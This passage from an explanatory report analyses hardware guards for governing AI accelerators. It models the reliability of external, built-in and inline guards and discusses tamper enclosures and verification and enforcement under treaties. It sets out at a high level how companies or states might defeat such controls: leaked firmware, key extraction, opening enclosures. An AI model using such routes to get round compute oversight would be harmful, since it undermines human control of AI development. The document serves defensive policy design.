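Heat alone probably doesn't rule out an enclosure. Petrie and colleagues considered a copper wall 2 centimetres thick, pressed against a die of 820 square millimetres that gives off 700 watts. The temperature difference across the wall would be:

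(700 ÷ 0.00082) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 43°C

The 401 is copper's thermal conductivity. If cooling held the outside at 20°C, the die would run at about 63°C, which is acceptable. A real wall would contain a sensor mesh and conduct heat less well than solid copper. Liquid cooling could instead run inside the casing, but then either the pipes would have to cross the boundary or the boundary would have to include a heat exchanger.

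The size of the enclosures is a compromise between security and repairs. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators needs 16,000 enclosures if each holds one chip, but only 223 if each holds a rack of 72 chips. An attacker who opens one rack gets everything in it. Larger enclosures are easier to build around existing equipment, but each is more likely to contain something that needs fixing. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed rack can keep working after a few failures.

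False alarms are expensive if the response destroys the accelerator. At a hypothetical rate of one false alarm per thousand accelerators a year, the same cluster would lose 16 healthy accelerators annually.

Some enclosures need no battery because they derive a secret key by measuring tiny physical irregularities in the casing. Damage to the casing changes those measurements, and the key is lost. If the accelerator needs that key to decrypt its firmware, tampering leaves it unusable. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner would need to obtain the decrypted firmware only once, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, to restart every accelerator they had opened. The protection of every chip would then depend on keeping the same firmware secret.

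Enclosures that only leave evidence of tampering are simpler. Inspectors could adapt the seals and cameras they use to monitor nuclear material. People have defeated some older seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

### A simple model

The comparison between an external guard that relies on encryption and a built-in guard comes down to four chances:

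- a is the chance that the accelerator's own enforcement holds.
- g is the chance that an external guard applies its rules correctly.
- c is the chance that the pairing and the connection to the external guard hold.
- p is the chance that a built-in guard applies its rules correctly.

The external design works only if the first three all hold, so its chance is a × g × c. The built-in design works with chance a × p. Here are the results for the invented figures a = 0.95, g = 0.98 and p = 0.90:

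| Chance that pairing and connection hold (c) | External guard | Built-in guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 88.4% | 85.5% |
| 0.90 | 83.8% | 85.5% |

Since a appears in both formulas, it cancels out of the comparison. The external guard is better only if:

g × c > p

With these figures, the external guard is the better choice only if c exceeds 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.918. It makes far fewer mistakes, but it loses that advantage if pairing fails more than about 8% of the time. For a licence check, p might be as high as g, and the external guard would then do worse unless pairing was perfect. For a workload classifier that has to fit on the die, p might be much lower. Better audits could raise either number.

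The value of a doesn't affect which design works more often, but it limits both. Even a perfect external guard with perfect pairing would work only 95% of the time. Raising a to 0.99 increases the chance of working to 92.2% for the external design (with c = 0.95) and 89.1% for the built-in one.

The meaning of the percentages depends on whether the accelerators fail together or separately. If the failures come from flaws in a shared design, 88.4% means an 11.6% chance that the owner can free every accelerator. If each accelerator fails separately, it means the owner can free about 1,850 out of 16,000.

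An inline guard in a shared enclosure does not depend on the accelerator's enforcement or on the pairing, so it works with probability e × g, where e is the chance that the enclosure holds. At e = 0.95 that is 93.1%, better than either of the other designs. It matches the built-in guard's 85.5% when e is about 0.87. But if states can "likely" break the best enclosures, e is below 0.5 against a state, and the result is below 49%. The other designs would also do worse against a state, but nobody has estimated by how much.

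### Shared flaws

Multiplying the chances assumes that the parts fail independently. This is doubtful if the guard and the accelerator share a root-of-trust design, cryptography or a firmware signing key.

If the individual chances stay the same, shared flaws help a design in which every part has to hold, because the failures overlap. Suppose the built-in guard also misapplies its rules in every case where the accelerator's enforcement fails. The built-in design then fails 10% of the time instead of 14.5%, so its chance of holding is 90%, compared with 88.4% for the external design. Overlap could also raise the external design's chance, to at most 95%, but a built-in guard is likely to share more flaws with its accelerator than an external one would.

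Sharing usually changes the individual chances as well. For example, running the rules on the same processor as the link controls lowers a for the built-in design only. If a fell to 0.90, the built-in design would work 81% of the time, assuming independence. Using the same a for both designs therefore overstates the chance that a poorly isolated built-in guard works.

### When one guard checks another

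The formula changes if the accelerator has both guards and runs only when both approve. A forbidden job now gets past the guards only if both fail, so the chance that the design works is:

a × [1 − (1 − g × c) × (1 − p)]

With c = 0.95 this is 94.3%, and with c = 0.90 it is 93.9%. In the second case the external guard alone is worse than the built-in one alone, but adding it still raises the result from 85.5% to 93.9%. Comparing g × c with p shows which guard to choose if there can be only one, but it can't show that a second guard is redundant.

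Shared flaws lower the result here. Suppose the built-in guard makes the same mistake whenever the external guard misapplies a rule. With c = 0.95, the result drops from 94.3% to 92.7%. Having different teams write the two sets of rules would reduce this overlap. However, adding guards cannot raise the result above a, and each additional guard can also block legitimate work by mistake.

An enclosure can act as a second layer in a similar way. If an inline guard shares an enclosure with an accelerator and is also paired with it, the accelerator's enforcement matters only when the casing fails:

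g × [e + (1 − e) × a × c]

Even with e at 0.5, this gives 93.2% when c is 0.95. That is probably too optimistic, because someone who has opened the casing has much better access to the accelerator. The value of a would therefore be lower in the cases where it is needed.

### Domestic oversight

Petrie and Aarne consider how a guard would fare in several settings, which differ in who the attacker is and what they can risk. Under domestic regulation, the likely attacker is an AI company that wants to break the rules without getting caught. Any employee might report the plan, so the company could share it with only a few trusted people. It could physically tamper with only as many accelerators as it could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to prefer exploiting ambiguities in the rules, or firmware flaws that it could pass off as accidents. They compare this to the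 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped the company cheat on tests of its cars.

This setting favours a built-in guard, possibly as firmware on existing accelerators if the rules are simple. The regulator can usually trust the manufacturer and order it to fix flaws, so separate auditing is worth less. Pairing the accelerator with an external chip also adds another part that can fail. An enclosure only needs to leave evidence of tampering for inspectors. The main exception is complicated rules about workloads, which could make p low enough that an external guard is the better choice.

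### Verifying a treaty

A state that secretly breaks a treaty can use hundreds of specialists. It may also have helped design or manufacture the hardware, and Petrie and Aarne warn that deliberate weaknesses in an enclosure or guard could be very hard to rule out. Each state would also worry that a rival could sabotage its AI work by hiding something in the guard that introduced subtle errors, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges.

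An inline external guard in a tamper-evident enclosure suits this setting best. Rival governments can examine the guard together, and with the enclosure the formula no longer includes *a*, which they have little means of checking.

The state also has to hide any tampering from inspectors. Suppose it has altered 1,000 of 16,000 accelerators, and inspectors examine 50 at random. If they always recognise tampering, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered accelerator. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance is still about 80%. Ansari argues for likely detection over perfect tamper-proofing, and compares this approach with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of violations.

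### Enforcing a treaty against open defiance

Evidence of tampering is of little use once a state has openly abandoned the treaty. The state can expel the inspectors, put thousands of experts to work and ruin as many accelerators as it likes while they practise. If only a casing holds an inline guard to its accelerator, the state can remove the guard and use the accelerator normally, unless the casing destroys the accelerator first. Encrypted links offer more protection because removing the guard leaves the accelerator without keys, but the state can then attack the mechanism that makes the accelerator refuse plaintext, or try to extract a guard's private key.

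This setting favours enforcement in many places on the accelerator die, with permissions that expire, because the state then has to spend resources unlocking each chip. Embedded off-switches are the closest published design. Ansari questions them because the blocks lie exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary, and because 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add defences against physical attacks. A tamper-responsive enclosure around the whole accelerator would add another obstacle, even if a state could eventually get through it.

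The defences need to hold only for a substantial part of a chip's useful life. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators stay in service for about three years, and that each new generation fixes the flaws found in the last. If other countries stopped supplying a state that broke the treaty, it would be left with ageing chips that lost value while it tried to unlock them. Nobody has yet built an accelerator with embedded off-switches, so it hasn't been possible to test whether the defences would hold for long enough.
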